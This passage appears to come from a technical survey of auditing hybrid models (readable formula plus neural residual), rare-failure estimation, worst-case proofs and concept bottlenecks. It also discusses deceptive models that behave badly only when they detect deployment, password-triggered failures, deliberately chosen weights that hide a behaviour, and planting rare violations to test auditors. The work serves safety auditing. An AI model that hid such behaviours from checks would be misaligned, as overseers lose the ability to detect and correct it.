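Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give two reasons to expect harmful distribution shifts. Attackers choose their inputs, as with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). A deceptive model might also behave badly only when it finds signs that it is in use rather than in training. They suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every input that could occur in use a nonzero probability. This makes the divergence finite but potentially enormous, so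 the auditor has to show that failures are extremely rare under $P$.

### What failure-free tests can show

An auditor could test the full model without analyzing the residual. If the model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. This drops below 5% when $pn$ exceeds $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. So after $n$ tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

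Setting $3/n$ equal to $s^2/t^2$ shows how many clean tests a small residual is worth:

| Root mean square of the residual, with $t = 1$ | Largest possible share of unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs per million requests | Failure-free tests that give the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 100 | 30,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001% | 1 | 3,000,000 |

A root mean square of 0.1 gives about the same bound on the violation rate as 300 clean tests, which most auditors could run in an afternoon. The size of the residual is more useful when violations are hard to recognize. Tests can only catch failures that somebody has defined and can detect, whereas the bound $s^2/t^2$ covers every violation that needs a deviation of at least $t$, including kinds that nobody has thought of. But someone must first show that the readable part is safe by that margin.

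Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one harmless answer to a prompt is weak evidence that later answers will also be harmless. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

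Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could account for some of this. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once in 10,000 tries.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When the failure rate is far below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ inputs almost always contains no failures, so the auditor can't distinguish a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Importance sampling is the standard solution. The auditor draws inputs from a different distribution that makes failures common, then weights each failing input by its original probability divided by its new one. For instance, if a failing input's probability is one in a million under the original distribution and one in ten under the new one, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure.

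Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model's top prediction was a chosen token, and they picked tokens for which this happens on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They established the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs through each model, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

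Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the token and apply importance sampling. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, instead takes the activation vectors just before the output, splits each into two uncorrelated pieces, and pairs every first piece with every second piece. From 65,536 real vectors this would give about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the share of them that would produce the token is the estimate of its probability. The importance-sampling methods did best, but all three beat ordinary sampling.

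In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the same benchmark and found that the ranking of methods depends on how errors are scored. For the rarest tokens, the searches often find no triggering input and estimate a probability of zero. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated pieces need not be independent.

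Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the rare event through a series of easier thresholds. For example, nine steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a billion. The method's estimates were usually closer to the truth than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but the latter did better under the scores a safety auditor would probably prefer, which penalize underestimates heavily.

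Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling leads the model to a bad answer. Angell and colleagues push the model's activations toward harmful answers, sample from this altered model, and reweight the samples to correct for the change. They match the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model's weights instead, using a training signal that rises as an answer gets closer to the failure. They don't need any examples of the failure to start. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting where they could best check the answers, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even counting training.

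In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and repeatedly move the sampling budget toward unfinished answers that look more likely to end badly, based on the model's internal activations.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a bad answer to each prompt in a small test set, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution.

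None of these methods gives an upper limit the way $3/n$ does. Suppose a model fails on one input in 100 million through a route that the search finds easily, and on one in a million through a password that the search never finds. Importance sampling is still correct on average, because the rare run that happened to draw the password would give it an enormous weight. But nearly every run would return an estimate a hundred times too low.

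Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case in which a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No feasible search could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random. This is one reason they remain interested in methods that don't search.

### Capping the residual

A guarantee for every input needs a limit on the residual's largest value. If a network's raw output is $u(x)$, a designer can define the residual as

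$$r(x) = c\,\tanh(u(x)),$$

which always lies between $-c$ and $c$, whatever the network has learned. If the readable part stays more than $c$ away from anything unsafe, the full model is safe on every input. Distribution shift doesn't matter, and neither does the rarity of the input.

In the original scorecard, a bankrupt applicant can score at most 380 points and needs 520 for a loan, so they fall at least 140 short. If the network can add at most 100 points, the total can't exceed 480, and no bankrupt applicant gets a loan. This cap also rules out System B's 300-point bonus.

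The margin must be calculated from the card in use. In the example where the network adds back the bankruptcy deduction at night, orthogonalization cut the card's deduction to 100 points. Bankrupt applicants could then reach 480 on the card, leaving a margin of 40, so a cap of 100 would no longer be enough.

Some requirements can be guaranteed only if the residual is kept small. Suppose the lender also wants to refuse every applicant with two or more missed payments. These applicants can score up to 500 points on the original card, so the margin is only 20. A cap below 20 points would enforce the rule but would also prevent most of the corrections that made the network worth adding.

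Other requirements have no margin, because the readable part lacks the relevant information. If a branch leaves the bankruptcy field blank, a bankrupt applicant can still get 580 points from the card alone, and no cap on the network would prevent the loan.

For an SAE, a cap would limit the length of the leftover vector $h - \hat h$ at one layer. The model's output comes many layers later, so the auditor also needs to know how much those layers can amplify a small difference.

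### Limiting how fast the residual can change

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Unlike a cap, a Lipschitz constant doesn't limit the size of the output. For example, a residual of +150 for every applicant has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

A Lipschitz limit $L$ prevents a residual from being large on one input and small on all its neighbors. If $|r| = t$ at some point, then $|r|$ is at least $t - Ld$ at distance $d$, and these nearby values raise the mean square. For example, if $L = 1$ and a single input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a residual that reaches 1 anywhere must have a root mean square of at least about 0.58. An auditor who measures 0.1 can therefore rule out a deviation of 1 anywhere in that range.

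This limit gets much weaker as the number of inputs grows. With ten independent inputs of the same kind, a residual can reach 1 in a corner of the input space while its root mean square is only 0.006, because the neighborhood where it has to stay large is a tiny share of a ten-dimensional space. The activation vectors of language models have thousands of dimensions.

*LiD-GLM* builds a Lipschitz limit into a hybrid model. It starts from a linear formula and lets a neural network $\nu$ adjust each input before the formula uses it:

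$$\eta = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i\,\bigl(x_i + \nu_i(x)\bigr).$$

The residual is $\sum_i \beta_i\nu_i(x)$. The user chooses an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of $\nu$. If the limit is zero, the model reduces to the linear formula. If the limit is below 1, each adjusted input $x_i + \nu_i(x)$ always rises when $x_i$ rises and the other inputs stay the same.

How much freedom the network needs depends on the data. In a model of cars' fuel consumption, the limit was 0.99, but an exact calculation after training showed that the network had used only 0.522. With the same limit, a model of medical insurance costs used 0.984. For predicting strokes among 40,849 patients, the best limit was around 14. In one model with a limit of that size, only 9% of the variance in the adjusted heart-disease variable came from heart disease itself, so the variable's coefficient described little. A model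 with a limit of 1.16 fitted less well but still clearly beat logistic regression.

Even a Lipschitz limit below 1 doesn't guarantee that a readable coefficient has the right sign, because the network can use one input to adjust another. Suppose the formula is $\eta = x_1 + 10x_2$, the two inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, and the network subtracts $0.5|x_1|$ from $x_2$. The network's Lipschitz constant is 0.5. When $x_1$ is positive, each unit increase in $x_1$ changes the output by $1 - 10 \times 0.5 = -4$, although the readable coefficient is +1. Orthogonalization would change this split only by a constant, because $|x_1|$ is uncorrelated with both inputs.

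Lipschitz limits also grow quickly when a model stacks several layers. LiD-GLM's network consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input. If the corrections have constants $L_1, \dots, L_m$, the proof in its appendix implies that the whole stack deviates from the identity by a function with constant at most

$$(1 + L_1)(1 + L_2)\cdots(1 + L_m) - 1.$$

Two blocks with a constant of 0.9 can reach 2.61, and five blocks with a constant of 0.99 can reach about 30.

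Transformers have a similar structure, since each layer adds its output to the activation vector. Suppose, for illustration, that every layer's addition has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. An error at one layer could then grow by a factor of 1.5 at each later layer, or about 3,300 over twenty layers. The SAE's error would have to be below 0.0003 on every input to guarantee that the final activation vector moves by less than 1. The actual growth could be far smaller, but a Lipschitz constant describes only the worst case.

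### Proofs about small transformers

Knowing how a model works might make it possible to prove tighter worst-case bounds. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers with one attention head. Each model reads four integers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, and the models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

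Attention determines how much each of the four positions contributes to the answer. The models give most of their attention to the larger numbers, then copy the number they attend to. In the matrix that determines attention, the pattern that favors larger numbers is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, and everything else looks like noise.

To turn this description into a proof, the researchers assume the unexplained parts take whatever values would most harm the model's answer. If the answer is still right, they count that input as correct. The proved accuracy is the share of inputs that pass, and the guarantee holds for each of those inputs, however often it occurs in use.

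They wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on the description to different degrees. Here are five of them, with the number of arithmetic operations that each needs:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat many of those cases together | 2 million | 70.2% |
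| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention, with a careful bound on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same simplification, with a crude bound on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second strategy works because these models are guaranteed to be right on an input if they are right on every simplified version of it that has the same largest and last numbers and otherwise uses only numbers from the original.

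A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 mistakes, while the models make about 13,000 on average. A proved accuracy of 70.2% allows up to five million. The last two rows use the same simplified description of the model and differ only in how they bound what the description leaves out. A crude bound on that part is enough to make the guarantee useless.

The main obstacle was error with no known structure. The attention matrix is a product of several smaller matrices, and the researchers could approximate each one by its strongest pattern with a small error. But when they assumed those errors combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They could rule out the worst case by multiplying the matrices together, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work.

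Simple addition shows the same effect. Take 100 error terms, each +0.01 or −0.01. The magnitude of their total is typically around 0.1 if the signs are independent and random, but 1 if the signs are all the same. With random signs, a model with a margin of 0.5 would almost never fail, but a proof has to allow for identical signs unless it includes a reason why the signs can't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, understandable reason exists.

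The original experiments used tiny models without the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the non-attention layers) of ordinary transformers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers that use the method and recommends it for grading explanations from any source, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. The original experiments support this. Proofs that approximated the attention matrix by its strongest pattern gave tighter bounds for models in which that pattern was more dominant.

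Gross and colleagues suggest assuming that unstructured errors behave as random ones typically do, instead of bounding the worst case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show how well that can work. For normally distributed inputs, they calculate the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of each layer's activations without running any inputs through the network. On networks with random weights, they estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take.

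This is an estimate, though, and its accuracy guarantee holds on average over random weights. Training gives weights structure that random weights lack, and someone who wants to hide a behavior can choose weights deliberately. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to either case will require access to the training history or to the process that selected the weights.

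## Experiments where the true split is known

With real data, nobody knows which effects belong in the readable part. In a simulation, researchers choose the readable formula and the leftover themselves, generate data from their sum, and train a model on it. They can then check whether each effect ended up in the model's readable part or its leftover.

### The first simulations of semi-structured networks

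Rügamer and colleagues tested their orthogonalization cell this way in 2021. Each simulated dataset had 1,500 observations of ten inputs, all spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true predictor was

$$\eta = \bigl[\beta_1x_1 + f_1(x_1)\bigr] + \dots + \bigl[\beta_{10}x_{10} + f_{10}(x_{10})\bigr] + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

The straight-line effects $\beta_j x_j$ and the curves $f_j$ belong to the readable part, and the product of all ten inputs is the leftover. The network received all ten inputs, so it could have learned the readable effects too. The true linear coefficients ranged from 0.2 to 2, and the readable part recovered them with these errors:

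| Type of outcome | Root-mean-square error of the linear coefficients |
|---|---|
| Normal, noise of 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Normal, noise of 1 | 0.17 |
| Normal, noise of 10 | 1.27 |
| Counts | 0.04 |
| Yes or no | 0.69 |

The researchers call these errors reasonably small relative to the effects. That seems fair for three of the rows, but the errors of 1.27 and 0.69 are larger than many of the coefficients. The yes-or-no case matters most for safety because a safety label is also yes or no.

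They conclude that the network did not interfere with the readable effects. But they report no comparison with a model without the cell, so the experiment doesn't show how much the cell helped. The network also had almost nothing of its own to learn, because the product of all ten inputs is so small. The square of each input averages 1/3, so the product has a root mean square of $3^{-5}$, or about 0.004. Even the lowest noise level is 24 times larger.

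This leftover reaches 1 when every input variable is at its limit, but its size exceeds 0.5 on only about one input in 270 million. The shape is accidental, but it should worry a safety auditor. The reported errors are for the readable effects, so they would be the same whether or not the network had learned what happens in those corners of the input space.

### Constraining the network, or re-splitting it afterwards

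In 2023, Rügamer made the missing comparison by training models with no constraint, with the cell, and with no constraint followed by post-hoc orthogonalization. The true coefficients were evenly spaced between −2.5 and 2.5.

In most settings, the coefficients of the unconstrained model had a root-mean-square error above 1.5. With ten coefficients, guessing zero for all of them would give an error of 1.6, so a reviewer would have learned almost nothing from the fitted values. Both corrections generally recovered the coefficients well, although training with the cell sometimes went wrong. Since re-splitting doesn't change any predictions, the unconstrained model must have learned roughly the right effects and stored much of them in the network.

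The results were similar for curved effects such as $\cos(5x)$ and $-x^3$. The unconstrained model got the curves wrong, while the corrected models came close to a standard statistical fit without a network. All the models with networks somewhat underestimated the size of the effects, which Rügamer attributes to gradient-based training. The true function in this test was a sum of readable curves, so the ideal residual was zero.

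Constraining the network during training also has a cost. The extra training time grew in proportion to the number of readable terms, and with ten terms the constrained model needed several times as many iterations. Rügamer then compared prediction errors on six real datasets, where the true split is unknown but accuracy is easy to measure. These are the mean squared errors for the larger networks:

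| Dataset | Readable part alone | Network alone | Both, constrained during training | Both, re-split afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 119 | 22 | 113 | 14 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 63 | 120 | 57 |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Yacht | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Energy | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Forest fires | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On Airfoil, the constrained model did eight times worse than the re-split one, and its network contributed almost nothing. Rügamer attributes this to the harder optimization problem, since the cell doesn't in principle limit what the whole model can represent. Small batches may also have played a part by making the cell delete the network's output.

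For an auditor, this result shows a tradeoff between accuracy and readability. The constrained Airfoil model is inaccurate, but nearly all of it is readable. Re-splitting keeps the accuracy but also keeps a large residual. Adding the network, which nobody can read, removed 88% of the error that the readable part made alone.

### A sensor that seemed to have no effect

Rügamer, Liew and colleagues (2024), in *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks*, apply the same idea to data in which every input and output is a curve. They predict the turning forces at a person's joints from motion sensors. The readable part gives each sensor a weight surface $w(s,t)$ and contributes

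$$\int w(s,t)\,x(s)\,ds$$

to the force at time $t$, where $x(s)$ is the sensor's reading at time $s$.

Before correction, the readable part's surfaces for a gyroscope on the shank were blank, so a reviewer who trusted them would have concluded that the model does not use this sensor. After post-hoc orthogonalization, the surfaces showed clear patterns. For example, higher readings early in the movement lowered one of the hip forces during the first half.

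These are real recordings, so nobody knows the true surfaces. The blank surfaces are still good evidence of misplacement, because re-splitting only moves effects that the model already has. The researchers also ran simulations with a known surface, but without the deep network, so those runs can't show whether the correction recovers the true surface when a network can also fit the same effects.

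### OrthoReg and the pendulum

In all of these tests, the researchers fixed the list of readable terms in advance. Richter and Kilbertus tested the harder case, in which a sparsity penalty also has to choose the terms. Their main simulation is a damped pendulum with three additional forces:

$$\ddot\theta + \alpha\dot\theta + \omega_0^2\sin\theta = 0.3\cos(3\theta) + 0.25\,e^{-\theta^2} + 0.15\tanh(\dot\theta).$$

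The list of candidate terms contains everything needed for the left side, along with many terms the true equation doesn't use. It contains none of the three forces on the right, which make up the true leftover.

The experiments compared a sparse formula alone, a formula plus a network whose size is penalized, and OrthoReg, which instead penalizes the network's overlap with the candidate terms. The F1 score measures how well the chosen terms match the true ones, and a perfect match scores 1.

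| | Formula alone | Network with size penalty | OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Terms in the formula | 11.4 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Error on familiar data | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Error with changed parameters, main results | 3,400 | 790 | 2 |
| Error with changed parameters, appendix | 941 | 218 | 2.5 |

The pendulum, written as a pair of first-order equations, has three true terms that are on the list. If a method finds all three and chooses $k$ terms in total, its F1 score is $6/(k+3)$. With the average numbers of terms in the table, this formula gives 0.42, 0.61 and 0.91, close to the reported scores. So all three methods probably found the true terms, and OrthoReg did better because it added fewer false ones.

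On familiar data, OrthoReg's error in the rate of change was about a third higher than the size-penalized hybrid's, and its error in the predicted motion was almost 12 times as high. This is probably the shrinkage problem again. Near $\theta = 0$, the force $e^{-\theta^2}$ closely resembles a mixture of a constant and $\cos\theta$, both of which the formula could express. The sparsity penalty discourages including these terms in the formula, and the overlap penalty discourages using the network to make up the difference, so some of the force goes unfitted.

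The last two rows describe the same setting, but the paper gives different errors for the two baselines in its main results and its appendix, so OrthoReg's advantage over the size-penalized hybrid is somewhere between 90-fold and 400-fold. OrthoReg's absolute error is less impressive. Richter and Kilbertus divide each error by the squared size of the true signal, and OrthoReg scored about 2, while a model that always predicted zero would score 1.

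Their second system, the Duffing oscillator, behaves like a ball with friction that can settle in either of two valleys. They trained on motion in one valley and tested in the other. OrthoReg had the lowest error, 4.9, compared with 7.5 for the size-penalized hybrid and 11.0 for the formula alone. They take this as a sign that OrthoReg's formula carries over to the unseen valley, but a model that left the ball at rest in the wrong valley would have an error of about 4, lower than all three. The size-penalized hybrid's error also varied by 6.2 between runs, so the difference between it and OrthoReg could be due to chance. They note that earlier work proved that flexible models can't in general learn the behavior of a valley they have never seen.

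OrthoReg's advantage also depends on clean data. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or more, all three methods did about equally badly, with F1 scores between 0.2 and 0.4. With irregularly timed observations, OrthoReg scored 0.31 and the others 0.30. In a predator-prey simulation, the three methods had the same small error on familiar data, but their F1 scores were only 0.22 to 0.24. Each formula had about 15 to 17 terms, most of them false. A hybrid model can therefore predict familiar data well even when its readable part is mostly wrong.

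### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied residuals that arise by subtraction. They trained small transformers, simplified one component at a time, and compared the simplified models with the originals on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They controlled the task and knew exactly how each test set differed from the training data, though they didn't specify the true split themselves.

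In the first task, the model reads a string of brackets of 20 types and predicts the next closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The training strings had brackets nested up to ten deep. The two-layer models were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more than ten deep.

The second layer finds the matching bracket by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues collected these for 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions along which they vary most, a common first step in interpretability work. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often failed on new patterns that the original got right. Replacing the keys and queries with a limited number of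 typical examples had a similar effect.

The researchers traced part of the problem to how the models represent nesting depth. One of the strongest directions distinguishes odd depths from even ones, which helps a lot on familiar strings, but the original model also relies on finer distinctions. With eight directions, the simplified model got some cases wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

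A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. It gives all its attention to the top-ranked bracket, while the original spreads attention over several. It matched the original closely on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. This error is worse for safety because a reviewer would expect the original to be more reliable than it is.

The second task used four-layer models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because other clues in real code help to predict the right bracket. The largest gap came from simplifying a single attention head that copies words from earlier in the text. For repeated words, agreement fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

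These results resemble the earlier example in which $x_2x_3$ looks exactly like $x_2$ as long as $x_3$ is always 1. The residual can be close to zero on the data used to build the simplification and still matter a lot elsewhere. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar inputs when building the simplification might help, but someone has to know which inputs those are. They also point out that the simplification could still lose a feature that is important for new inputs if that feature accounts for little of the variance.

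The models were tiny even for 2023, and simplifying whole circuits at once might produce larger gaps. The synthetic-data tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a related weakness in SAEs, which mostly missed the rare features. In the bracket experiments, the simplification mostly lost things the original model needed to get new cases right. The same method could lose a harmful behavior just as easily, but these experiments didn't include one.

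### What it would take to plant a rare behavior

None of the experiments above deliberately puts a rare or harmful behavior into the residual. They show that training can put readable effects in the wrong place, and that researchers can often move them back if their list includes the right terms. But a rare violation would barely change the scores used in these experiments.

Suppose researchers simulated System B, the scorecard with 300 extra points for one applicant in 10,000, and added noise with a standard deviation of 30 points. A model that included everything except the bonus would have a mean squared error of 909 instead of 900. The readable coefficients would hardly change. The usual tests would therefore give almost the same result whether or not the network had learned the bonus.

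The network probably wouldn't learn the bonus for the special employer code from a simulation of the usual 1,500 applicants, because 86% of such datasets would contain nobody with that code. The researchers would have to add such applicants to the training data, then confirm that the trained network awards the bonus.

They could then train a second model without the bonus and give auditors both models, along with ordinary data in which the code is rare or missing. An audit based only on the readable part or on average errors would identify the unsafe model little better than chance. The researchers could repeat this with rarer and rarer codes to measure how rare a violation has to be before a given method stops finding it.

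## Concept models with a side channel

A list of named concepts for photographs or X-rays almost always leaves out something the prediction needs. Two bird species can share every listed color and wing shape, and a model that uses only the list cannot distinguish them. Designers add a side channel to supply the missing information, but nobody can interpret what it carries.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned trained image classifiers into concept models. For each concept, such as stripes, they took 50 pairs of images with and without it and found the direction in the classifier's activation vectors that best separates the two groups. An image's position along that direction is its concept score. They trained a sparse linear function, $g$, to predict the class from these scores, then froze $g$ and trained a second linear function, $r$, on the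 whole activation vector to correct $g$'s mistakes.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the original classifier was right 70.1% of the time. The formula alone, with 170 concepts, was right 52.0% of the time, and adding the residual raised this to 68.0%. With a longer list of concepts taken from text descriptions, the formula alone reached 60.0%. For detecting malignant skin lesions in one dataset, eight concepts alone gave an AUC of 0.947, close to the original's 0.963.

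Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual changed predictions mostly when the formula's prediction was uncertain, and that these changes corrected mistakes. This result is reassuring about ordinary test photographs, but a residual that misbehaves on rare inputs could also produce it.

They also tested whether people can repair such a model by editing its formula. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. Setting the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table" and rescaling the other weights should improve accuracy on the test photographs. Over ten such scenarios, the edit raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points without the residual and 5.8 points with it. The residual reads the whole activation vector, so it can still use information about the dog. But the difference between the two gains is only about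 1.8 standard errors, and in a separate study where 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, the gains were almost equal (9.9 and 9.4 points).

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, divide up the inputs instead of adding a correction to every output. A selector uses an image's concept values to determine whether a set of logical rules should handle it. If so, the rules alone give the answer. Another network learns the difference between the original classifier and the rules, and the researchers extract a second set of rules from that network. They repeat this until the rules cover at least 90% of the images or the last network's accuracy falls below 70%.

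This design helps an auditor because the last network can't affect any image that the rules handle, and a log can record which images it received. A hospital could then send those images to a doctor. Otherwise, up to a tenth of the images (or more, if low accuracy ended the process early) get an answer with no readable explanation, and these tend to be the hardest cases.

### When the residual makes the concepts irrelevant

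Many designers train the concept part and the residual together, so the part that learns faster can account for most of an effect that both could express. Suppose the true effect of a missed payment on a credit score is −40 points, and both the lender's card (the concept part) and its network (the residual) can express it. Both start at zero, and training adjusts each in proportion to the remaining error, but the network adjusts nine times as fast. When the error reaches zero, the network accounts for −36 points and the card for −4. Because the predictions are now right, training doesn't shift any of the effect back to the card.

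Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, measured how far this goes in image models. For CIFAR-100, their concepts were 20 broad groups of five classes each, so even a perfect concept leaves a one-in-five guess. After training, they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, then with those of a randomly chosen other image, and finally scrambled the residual. The table gives the accuracy in each case:

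| Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Scrambled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Plain residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Residual with a correlation penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| Residual decorrelated by whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| Residual with a mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

With a plain residual, giving the model concepts from the wrong image lowers accuracy by one percentage point, so the model hardly depends on its concepts. Yet supplying the true concepts raises accuracy by 12 points. An auditor who ran only the second test, which is the usual one, might conclude that the model depends heavily on its concepts.

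The two methods that target correlation made almost no difference. Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, as the product $x_2x_3$ did earlier, and both methods remove correlation only approximately. Penalizing an estimate of mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are independent, worked much better.

In a second dataset, models grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical findings that nearly determine the grade. Given the true findings, the concept-only model was right 96% of the time. The model with a plain residual was right only 78% of the time, because its predictions still depended on the residual when it was no longer needed. A radiologist who corrected every finding would have gotten more accurate grades without the side channel, which added just three points of accuracy in ordinary use. The mutual-information penalty raised the residual model's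 accuracy after correction to 94%, but lowered its accuracy in ordinary use from 72% to 67%.

Zabounidis and colleagues blocked training signals from the final prediction to the concept scores. The concepts lost their influence anyway, because the final layer, which combines the concepts with the residual, was still trained on both at once.

A residual that is fully independent of the concepts could still be dangerous. Suppose a sticker appears in the corner of some X-rays, regardless of the knee's condition. A residual that changes the grade whenever it detects the sticker is independent of every clinical finding.

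### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose the Sidechannel Independence Score. They compute each prediction twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by values that don't depend on the input. The score is the share of inputs on which the two predictions agree. It resembles the count of changed lending decisions for FINDR.

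Models trained only for accuracy scored low. One task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts, so the concepts completely determine the answer. Models that could compute the sum from the concepts still relied on the side channel. Others had to rely on it because their final layer was too simple. For instance, a linear layer can't compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present unless the side channel supplies combinations of those concepts. Keeping the final layer simple so that it's interpretable can therefore increase a model's reliance on the unexplained side channel.

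Debot and Marra then added a training penalty on the difference between the two predictions. In a linear model that predicts from a photograph whether a celebrity is young, most of the weight moved from unnamed side-channel variables to concepts such as gray hair, while accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead randomly drop the side channel during training. When Debot and Marra tried dropout, it reduced reliance on the side channel only as far as it could without hurting accuracy.

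The score is an average, so rare effects barely change it. For the scorecard that gives 300 extra points to one applicant in 10,000, the score would be at least 99.99%. Estimating the score also takes more data than Debot and Marra suggest. They say that a score of 60% measured on 1,000 inputs has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus two points, but the inequality they use gives plus or minus 4.3. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two points would take about 4,600 inputs.

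### Concept scores that carry unnamed information

Concept variables can also contain hidden information, even without a side channel. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both is always "no", which provides no information about whether a digit is odd or even. But a second network given only the two scores predicted odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

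The scores are probabilities that vary with how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, and this variation reflects the digit's general shape. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so leakage can occur even when that network isn't trained for the final task.

Joint training can make leakage worse. In another experiment, three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the answer by majority vote, but the model had variables for only two of them. When those two agree, they settle the vote, and when they differ, the third decides. The best possible AUC from the two true concepts is therefore

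$$1 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.875,$$

because a random positive case and a random negative case are indistinguishable a quarter of the time, and a guess is then wrong half the time. The trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept variables must have encoded the third concept as well.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

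$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

which is how much the exact scores $\hat c$ reduce uncertainty about the answer $y$ for someone who already knows the on-or-off concepts $c$. In the voting example, the two true concepts leave half a bit of uncertainty on average, and the scores remove nearly all of it.

Some designers add a spare, unnamed variable, hoping it will absorb the missing concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues tested this, the spare variable didn't reliably absorb it, and the named variables still carried information about other concepts. Decorrelating the concepts didn't stop this leakage either.

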